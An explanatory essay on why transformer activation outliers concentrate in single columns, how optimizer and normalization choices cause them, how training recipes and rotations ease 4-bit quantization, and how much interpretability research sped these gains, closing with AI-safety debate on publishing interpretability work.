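From 2023, interpretability researchers also used the quantization engineers' measurements to ask why outliers line up with single columns, which engineers don't need to know to repair a trained model. The researchers mainly suspect Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers, because it adjusts each weight on its own scale. Engineers have since used this idea to train models that withstand 4-bit rounding much better than ordinary ones, but the advantage is small once both get a good rotation-based repair.

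### Why single columns?

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, all at the AI company Anthropic, begin *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) with the outliers that Dettmers had reported the year before. They mention the question of what the outliers represent, but focus on why each one appears in a particular column.

In theory, the columns of the residual stream have no special role, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues later used this fact to build QuaRot. If training picked directions arbitrarily, a strong feature would add only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ columns. When large values keep appearing in the same few columns, something must be favouring those columns. The Anthropic researchers call such a favoured set of axes a privileged basis.

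Interpretability researchers first reproduced the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 columns. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 columns contained a value above 6 somewhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. Dettmers and colleagues had counted at most seven columns in much larger models, partly because their definition was stricter.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Elhage and colleagues turned to kurtosis. For one token's vector $x$ with mean $\mu$, it is

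$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

If no column is special, the kurtosis should average about 3. Random directions are usually generated by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector, so a feature that points in a random direction contributes normally distributed values to the columns. The sum of several such features is also normally distributed, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

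In a row of 1,280 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, replacing a single value with 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 across the whole row, typically contributing about 0.56 in magnitude to each value, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The Anthropic model also had a kurtosis far above 3 in its own columns and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis shows that the columns matter, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because the features might be normally distributed.

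### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious suspect because of its mean subtraction and per-column scales. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with neither, using one scale $\alpha$ for all columns:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_i = \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly worse. *BERT Busters* and *Outlier Suppression* had both linked outliers to the per-column scales, but this model produced outliers without those scales.

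The Anthropic team next tested whether the outliers came from the limited precision of ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Two other researchers, Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein, had speculated that floating-point sums lose accuracy when they mix large and small numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different columns. The team took the trained model with the modified normalization and built a random rotation into its weights, as QuaRot later did. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

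Precision could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both trained about as well as the ordinary model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis at the feed-forward input |
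|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3 |

When all the blocks shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the columns where the blocks compute and vanished from the residual stream that connects them. When each block had its own rotation, the blocks had no columns in common and the outliers nearly disappeared. A single layer therefore has little effect, and large outliers form only when many layers act on the same columns. Both models trained normally, so a transformer doesn't seem to need its outliers to line up with columns.

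### The case against Adam

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and updates each weight separately:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. SGD changes the first weight 100 times as much as the second. Adam's first step changes both equally, because it divides each gradient by its own size. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into components of about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam then moves equally along both new axes, which in the original coordinates changes only the first weight. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

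The shared-rotation model fits this explanation because its weights and outliers used the same axes. But Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally. They had reached it by elimination, as the strongest remaining column-dependent operation that they knew of, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible. They also did not run some follow-up experiments.

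The most direct test is to train the same model without Adam. In 2024, researchers outside Anthropic did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a tiny model.

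Kaul, Ma and colleagues at Huawei's London laboratory got a similar result with GPT-2-style models in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (a related optimizer that also rescales each weight's gradient) and about 3 with SGD. Their SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so the comparison at equal loss in the smaller model is cleaner.

Kaul and colleagues also tried Miller's softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing. It cut the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 percent, but the outliers remained. This supports treating outlier dimensions as a separate problem from attention sinks. To address the outliers, they used OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients so that Adam keeps its averages in a different basis from the weights. With both changes, rounding the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits raised its perplexity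 only from 13.3 to 13.6.

Kaul and colleagues don't credit anyone else when they explain why they suspected the optimizer. But they cite other interpretability papers from Anthropic, so they may well have known about the privileged-basis experiments.

### What some outlier columns do

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, investigated what outliers represent. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a column as an outlier if its median size across passages was in the top 1 percent of all values in that layer. Each model had 4 to 38 such columns, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

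The table gives the accuracy of next-word predictions for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Outlier columns | Intact | Outlier columns set to zero | All other columns set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
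| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random columns never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its 36 outlier columns left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. To see why, the researchers split each token's score into two parts, where $h$ is the final hidden state, $U_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, and $O$ is the set of outlier columns:

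$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{i\in O} h_i U_{ti} + \sum_{i\notin O} h_i U_{ti}$$

The outlier columns added about 5 to the score for "the" even when Pythia correctly predicted a rarer word such as "States", so the other 5,084 columns had to outweigh that addition. The outlier columns therefore act as a nearly constant bias towards common words, which is a sensible default because common words are often right.

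Only five of the eight models clearly work this way. Gemma and OPT hardly use their outlier columns, and in StableLM the columns serve a different purpose. Puccetti and colleagues had noticed the opposite effect in BERT, which tended to predict more common words after they removed its outliers. BERT is a different kind of model, and they identified its outliers differently.

Outlier columns can be useful even if the Adam explanation is right. A bias towards common words is a direction in the hidden state, and it would presumably work just as well if it were spread across every column. Quantization is harder because the bias is concentrated in a few dozen columns. The finding hasn't obviously helped engineers yet, though it suggests that they should preserve this bias rather than simply delete the columns.

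### How massive activations grow

Massive activations, the extreme values on single tokens, also depend on how the optimizer works. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examines small models trained for the study and saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. It reports that chance during training determines which columns are affected. The largest values were in column 207 in one run of a 51-million-parameter model and in column 263 in another. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, had none of their top three columns in common. In one of them, the final top three columns already had the largest values by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

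The researchers describe growth as a contest between Adam and weight decay, a standard training penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Let $w$ be the weights that write to a column and $\tilde{g}$ the gradient after Adam has rescaled it. The weights grow when

$$\frac{-\langle w, \tilde{g}\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2} > \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients pushed with a force of about 0.0001, far too little to withstand a decay of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push on the large columns exceeded the decay, while the push on random columns stayed near zero. Adam divides a small but steady gradient by its own small typical size, which makes it count for much more.

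Increasing the weight decay $\lambda$ shrank the massive activation, as this account predicts. Its peak size fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay about halved it. Engineers could use weight decay to limit these activations, but the experiments didn't measure the accuracy of quantized models, and those that changed training used a very small model. The study also found no explanation for why some large columns survive while others collapse.

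### Training models that are easier to round

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) combined the search for causes with quantization tests. The researchers repeated the normalization experiment and also found outliers in a version with no learned scales. They then removed the normalization layers before the attention and feed-forward blocks, which Elhage and colleagues had not tried.

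Their Outlier Protected block compensates for the missing normalization layers by shrinking what each block adds to the stream and preventing attention from collapsing onto a single token. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, kurtosis never exceeded 10, compared with more than 600 in the ordinary design, and the loss was about the same. (They average over tokens before computing kurtosis, so equal columns give a value of 1 rather than 3.) The run used only 6 billion tokens, which is very little for a model of that size. Still, normalization evidently contributes to outliers even when it treats every column alike. The Anthropic experiment had ruled out only the parts of LayerNorm that distinguish between columns as a cause.

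They also replaced AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with SOAP, which rotates the weights into a basis computed from the gradients, applies Adam there and rotates back. The table gives results for a 125-million-parameter OPT model, including a version with the gated attention from *Quantizable Transformers*. Within each pair of rows, only the optimizer differs.

| Design | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity, unquantized | Perplexity, W8A8 |
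|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing the optimizer made the ordinary design usable after quantization and also improved the unquantized models. Kurtosis only roughly predicts how much rounding degrades a model. The gated model with SOAP had a higher kurtosis than the ordinary one but degraded less.

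He and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper for an earlier version of their kurtosis measure, the normalization experiment and a similar result with random rotations, but they dispute its conclusion about normalization. They don't say that it gave them the idea of changing the optimizer. They also draw on the work of quantization engineers, taking their test setup from *Quantizable Transformers* and thanking Saleh Ashkboos, QuaRot's lead author, for discussions about rotations.

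Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a much longer training run. Their recipe has three parts:

- Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, replaces Adam everywhere except in the embeddings;
- normalization uses one learned scale for all columns;
- an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings spreads out any outliers that Adam creates there.

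The first two address the same suspected causes that the Anthropic team had examined. The table compares models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens of training.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 |
| Muon throughout | 361 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 |
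| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Replacing Adam did not eliminate the outliers. Even the model that never used it had an excess kurtosis of 361, although SGD had removed the effect completely in experiments on far smaller models. Other causes may matter more in longer training. The Anthropic team had equalized the normalization scales but kept Adam, and its model also still had outliers, so engineers may have to remove several causes at once.

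Park and colleagues then used the full recipe to train a model on a trillion tokens, which took about 2 percent longer than training with Adam. Excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. When rounded to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 percent on ten benchmarks. A matching model trained with Adam averaged 26.5 percent and was close to chance on several of them. But the version trained with the full recipe on a tenth as much text had scored 37.5 percent at 4 bits, so longer training seems to make a model harder to round even when it has no outliers.

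The trained model still had attention sinks, even without extreme values in a few columns. This fits the normalization experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

The influence of interpretability research is easier to see here. Park and colleagues say their recipe combines existing findings. They take the concept of a privileged basis from Elhage and colleagues, and say they chose Muon to remove that basis. They also cite the 12-million-parameter SGD experiment. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* instead traces the recipe to a 2023 quantization paper by Ahmadian and colleagues, which found that outliers depend on training conditions. Park and colleagues don't cite that paper.

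How much efficiency the recipe adds depends on what the engineer would otherwise have done. The next table gives 4-bit perplexities after several repairs.

| Repair | Trained with Adam | Outlier-safe recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| GPTQ with a partial rotation | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Plain rounding breaks a model trained without the recipe and leaves one trained with it weak. Simpler repairs work well on the recipe's model. After SpinQuant, though, the recipe's advantage is only 1.3 points, so training with Adam and rotating afterwards also recovers most of the lost performance.

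Changing the optimizer also does little for models that are already trained. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found in *S2D* that fine-tuning an Adam-trained image model with Muon left large outliers in place. They traced the extreme values to the few directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, and added a penalty that shrinks mainly those directions during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test by up to 7 percent with 4-bit weights and activations. They too attribute outliers to a privileged basis that Adam creates.

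## How much sooner did the gains arrive because of interpretability research?

Without interpretability research, the main fixes for outliers would probably have arrived a few weeks later at most, because engineers were already finding the facts they needed. The first designs that let an attention head do nothing might have taken most of a year longer, but they had little practical effect until large models adopted them around 2025. Both estimates rest on several guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and they depend even more on what counts as interpretability research.

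### What would have to be missing?

The simplest counterfactual removes the papers whose main aim was to understand models, such as those by Clark, Luo, Kovaleva and their colleagues, and keeps BERT, the hardware and the engineers. It doesn't account for what the researchers would have done instead. Kovaleva's group started from pruning, and if it had spent 2021 compressing models rather than writing *BERT Busters*, some gains might have come sooner, which would mean the paper delayed them. Nobody can estimate this effect with any confidence, so the calculations here leave it out.

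*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts findings about a model as having practical impact only if they inform decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". This test is too coarse for outliers. Someone would surely have plotted the activations of a failing 8-bit model eventually, so what matters is how much later that would have happened without interpretability research.

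### Discoveries that several people make

Sociologists of science have long studied cases where several people independently discover the same thing. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them. Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases make discoveries look "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He adds that this idea is itself an example, because scholars had kept rediscovering it for centuries.

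The blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger claim that Merton made in 1961. He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, so other scientists who made the same discoveries couldn't have borrowed them from him.

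Luo's paper was public, but the Qualcomm engineers seem to have made the same discovery without using it. Within ten months, Luo, Kovaleva's group and the Qualcomm team had each found outlier columns in BERT-style models by a different method. That suggests the outliers were easy to find, since anyone could download BERT and plot its hidden states.

Merton's stronger claim is that even a discovery with only one discoverer would eventually have been made by someone else. This is hard to refute, because other people stop looking for a finding once it is well known. The lack of a second discoverer is therefore poor evidence that the first was indispensable.

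Discoveries made at nearly the same time can also share a source. Merton wrote that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. A shared source matters for this estimate if it would not have existed without interpretability research. All three groups depended on BERT, which would have existed anyway. But the Qualcomm team took the no-op idea from Clark and colleagues' interpretability paper. If a second team had used that paper to reach the same explanation of outliers, the two teams would look like independent discoverers, but without the paper both might have missed the explanation.

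According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton thought that individual geniuses were not indispensable but did speed science up, since one of them could do the work of many lesser scientists. On that view, credit for an inevitable discovery should be measured by how much sooner someone's work made it happen.

### A formula for credit

A simple formula for the expected credit is

$$\text{credit} = u\,(1-p)\,m\,v$$

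where

- $u$ is the chance that the people who produced the gain used the interpretability finding;
- $p$ is the chance that, without it, they or someone else would have found the same thing at about the same time;
- $m$ is the delay in months if nobody had;
- $v$ is the value of having the gain one month earlier.

The formula allows only two outcomes, no delay or a delay of $m$ months, but a real delay could be any length. Choosing $p$ also takes some care, because a team that can use a finding could often have discovered it itself.

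The value $v$ should be measured against the best alternative at the time. Suppose users spend \$10 million a month running a certain kind of model, a new method saves 30 percent, and the next best method saves 20 percent. Then $v$ is \$1 million a month, not \$3 million. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other.

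The next table leaves out $v$ and shows the expected number of months gained, $u(1-p)m$. The values of $u$, $p$ and $m$ are all illustrative assumptions. The table uses the narrow definition of interpretability research, which is work whose main aim is to understand models.

| Gain | $u$ | $m$ | Months if $p=0.9$ | Months if $p=0.5$ | Months if $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of outlier columns | 0.1 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
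| Repair of single columns | 0.2 | 18 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| First published no-op designs | 0.9 | 24 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| Gates in Qwen models | 0.25 | 12 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Learned sinks in gpt-oss | 0.8 | 12 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

### The discovery itself

The first version of Luo's paper appeared ten months before the Qualcomm team's September 2021 paper, but earlier publication only helps if someone uses the work. If the engineers never used Luo's work, they made their discovery when they would have made it anyway, and a useful finding went unused for those ten months.

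The assumed $u$ is 0.1 because no transfer is visible. The 11-month delay runs from the Qualcomm paper to August 2022, when Dettmers and colleagues published their measurements of larger models. Those models failed so badly at 8 bits that somebody would have investigated by then, although Dettmers and colleagues had the Qualcomm paper to build on.

A high $p$ is most plausible because the Qualcomm team's debugging checklist led directly to the columns. With $p = 0.9$, interpretability research brought the discovery forward by about three days. Someone who thinks the engineers probably read Luo could raise $u$ to 0.5, which gives about 17 days. The estimate approaches 11 months only if the engineers certainly used the paper and nobody else was close to the same discovery.

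Even a month would have been worth little at this stage, since engineers could already get a good 8-bit BERT by retraining it.

### Repairing single columns

According to the documents, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant drew almost entirely on the work of other engineers. *Outlier Suppression* cites both Luo and *BERT Busters*, so $u$ shouldn't be zero, but its method failed on OPT-175B. Assuming $u = 0.2$ seems high for the fixes that worked on the largest models.

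Here too, $p$ should be high, because without the BERT papers engineers would still have had the Qualcomm study and the measurements in LLM.int8(), which together contain the facts that the repairs use. If $p$ is 0.9, the gains arrived about 11 days sooner.

The delay depends on which gain is meant. The assumed 18 months is roughly the time from LLM.int8() to QuaRot, which doesn't need to locate the outlier columns. Without outlier research, QuaRot might have arrived later, because it was developed with knowledge of outliers. But GPTQ, which appeared two months after LLM.int8(), was enough for someone who only wanted to fit a large model on fewer chips. Setting $m$ to 2 instead of 18 reduces the 11 days to about one.

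Getting these methods a month sooner would have been worth more than in the BERT case, because they made models with 175 billion parameters much cheaper to run. But interpretability research still deserves little credit if it barely changed when the methods arrived.

### Designs that let a head do nothing

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko et al.) credits the no-op idea to two interpretability papers, which justifies a $u$ of 0.9 for its designs.

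The delay is also easier to estimate, because Qiu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same gate two years later through a broad search for better performance. This is close to a test of how long the gate would have taken to find without the explanation, though an imperfect one, because they cite the earlier paper and might have known it when they chose their variants.

The hardest number to choose is $p$, the chance that the Qualcomm engineers would have thought of the no-op themselves. By 2021 they had seen the attention pattern that the no-op explains, and they might well have asked about it. However, their plotting tool also came from people trying to understand models. If $p$ is 0.5, the design arrived almost 11 months sooner, but any estimate from about two to 19 months is defensible.

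The paper that arrived sooner, however, tested only small models. Users benefited when large models adopted similar designs, and the last two rows of the table give separate estimates for those adoptions. The Qwen team's search would probably have succeeded anyway, so a $p$ of 0.9 seems reasonable and gives a gain of about nine days. The explanation probably mattered more for the learned sinks in gpt-oss, where a $p$ of 0.5 gives a gain of nearly five months.

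The value per month, $v$, is also uncertain. Rotation already repairs most of the damage in ordinary models, so a design without massive activations adds only the remaining difference in efficiency. Including the benefits of Qwen's gate for prediction and training would make $v$ much higher, but most of the credit for those benefits would go to the search that revealed them.

### Who counts as an interpretability researcher?

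A broader definition of interpretability research than the table's would include any interpretive analysis, such as the Qualcomm team's ablations and the outlier measurements in LLM.int8(). Without any of this work, engineers would have had models that failed at 8 bits and would not have known why.

For the repairs, $u$ would then be 1, because LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant both depend on such measurements. The new $p$ is the chance that engineers would have found an equally good method without looking inside the model, perhaps through QuIP's theory of rounding. If that chance is 0.5 and the delay is still 18 months, the credit is nine months. Under the narrow definition, with $p$ at 0.9, it was 11 days, so changing the definition alone makes the credit 25 times as large.

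In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, defends the broad definition. He argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and gives the study of outlier values and attention sinks as an example that has led to many fundamental improvements. Such analysis may be free-form and improvised, he writes, "but it is still interpretability work". He also thinks sceptics define the field too narrowly if they exclude the step from analysis to improvement.

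The best argument for his view is that an experiment is the same whatever its motive. Kovaleva and colleagues set outlier columns to zero to understand BERT, and Dettmers and colleagues did the same to larger models in a paper about saving memory. Both groups found that the models depend on a few columns. Dettmers presented his paper as a way both to save memory and to understand models, and it would be odd if the credit due to interpretability depended on which aim mattered more to him.

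One argument for the narrow definition is that it fits the decisions a credit estimate might inform. A university or a company can choose whether to fund a group that studies models for the sake of understanding them. Engineers will plot the activations of a model that has just failed anyway, so there is no real decision to make about that. The broad definition also risks making the claim true by definition. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of how such research influences language processing, concedes that nearly every scientific paper arguably contains some analysis. If all of that analysis counts as interpretability, then no improvement that anyone understood could have happened without interpretability.

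The narrow definition is the right one for judging whether a separate field of research sped up quantization. Potts's argument supports a different conclusion, that looking inside a model is worth the effort. The outlier repairs are good evidence for that, but they don't show that engineers needed someone else to do it for them.

Some papers are hard to classify under either definition. Mosbach and colleagues include all work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language-processing systems behave or work inside. The 2021 Qualcomm paper could plausibly qualify, since its title begins with "Understanding" and its abstract explains the outliers. Under the narrow definition, even the no-op designs belong only partly to interpretability research. The idea that a head may need to do nothing came from the 2019 papers, but the Qualcomm engineers worked out and tested the link to huge activations.

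### What language researchers think

No published study measures how many months interpretability research saved in quantization. The closest evidence is a survey question that Mosbach and colleagues put to 138 people in natural language processing about the field's progress over the previous five years. Most agreed that without findings from interpretability and analysis research, progress would have been slower but not impossible. People who worked on such research gave it less credit than people who didn't.

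Respondents also rated the importance of interpretability research for five areas. Seventy-two percent called it very important for work on bias, and 63 percent said the same for reasoning. Engineering for large language models, the area closest to quantization, came last, with 47 percent calling interpretability research somewhat important and 31 percent saying it wasn't important. This fits the record on outlier repairs, but the sample is a weak guide to industry because 41 percent of respondents were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher.

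The citation data look more favourable to interpretability research. Mosbach and colleagues built a graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from papers at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023. Papers on efficient methods cited interpretability and analysis work more often than papers in most other areas did. They also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability and analysis that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of that field's ten most-cited papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods.

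The influence is weaker among the most-cited papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, 22 had been strongly influenced by at least one interpretability or analysis paper and 28 by none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential work acknowledges such findings but probably isn't driven by them.

Citations are a poor measure of how much one paper sped up another. A citation count would link *Outlier Suppression* to *BERT Busters* even if the earlier paper had no effect on the later one. Citations can also miss real influence, since ideas can spread through conversation.

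Orgad and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 study, give a more pessimistic account of its results than its abstract does. They describe the influence of interpretability papers as mostly conceptual and say that most citations don't credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. But they expect interpretability to help with architecture by narrowing down the designs worth trying. The two gates are a fair example. The Qualcomm team started from an explanation and needed far fewer and smaller training runs than the Qwen team. But the Qwen search provided evidence that the gate improves a large model, which the explanation couldn't provide.

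### Does interpretability speed up AI?

Some AI safety researchers have asked the same question because they worry that interpretability makes AI more powerful faster than it makes AI safer, in which case $v$ could be negative. In the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) say that interpretability could speed up AI by producing an improvement directly, inspiring one, or giving engineers better tools. They judged that, up to then, work interpreting particular networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains".

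They warned that this might only reflect how immature the field was. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in a statement for the same post that interpretability had not yet affected capabilities or safety much, mostly because researchers weren't very good at it yet. Stephen Casper, another contributor, thought that much of the work might not be very relevant to engineers.

In the comments, James Payor argued that understanding a network often helps someone else build a more complicated one. One of his examples, which he admitted weren't great, was that it might let them "quantize the network better so they can run things faster". Understanding outliers did help people quantize networks better, but most of them had reached that understanding themselves, and keeping interpretability papers private would hardly have slowed the fixes for outliers.

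Hobbhahn and Chan allowed two exceptions, both papers inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. One introduced H3, a design whose computation grows with text length $n$ roughly as $n \log n$, compared with $n^2$ for ordinary attention. Replying to *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023), a post about H3, Chan argued that the design should change few minds. As far as he knew, claims of this kind had led to no real advances, especially not ones that lasted as models grew.

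Others have since disagreed with Chan. Potts lists H3 among the clear cases where interpretability led to improvements, and Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads with directly influencing Mamba. Designs that let an attention head do nothing may be another case, because they have survived in large models such as gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. But these designs don't refute Chan outright, because the influence on gpt-oss is probable but not documented, and the Qwen team could have found its gate without the explanation.

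In the discussion of H3, one commenter considered the whole field of interpretability harmful on balance. They argued that capabilities will benefit more than safety from any new insight, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow. If a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, one more way may add very little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could add a great deal. Quantization fits this reply well, because by 2024 engineers had several ways to cope with outliers, and losing any one of them would have made little difference.
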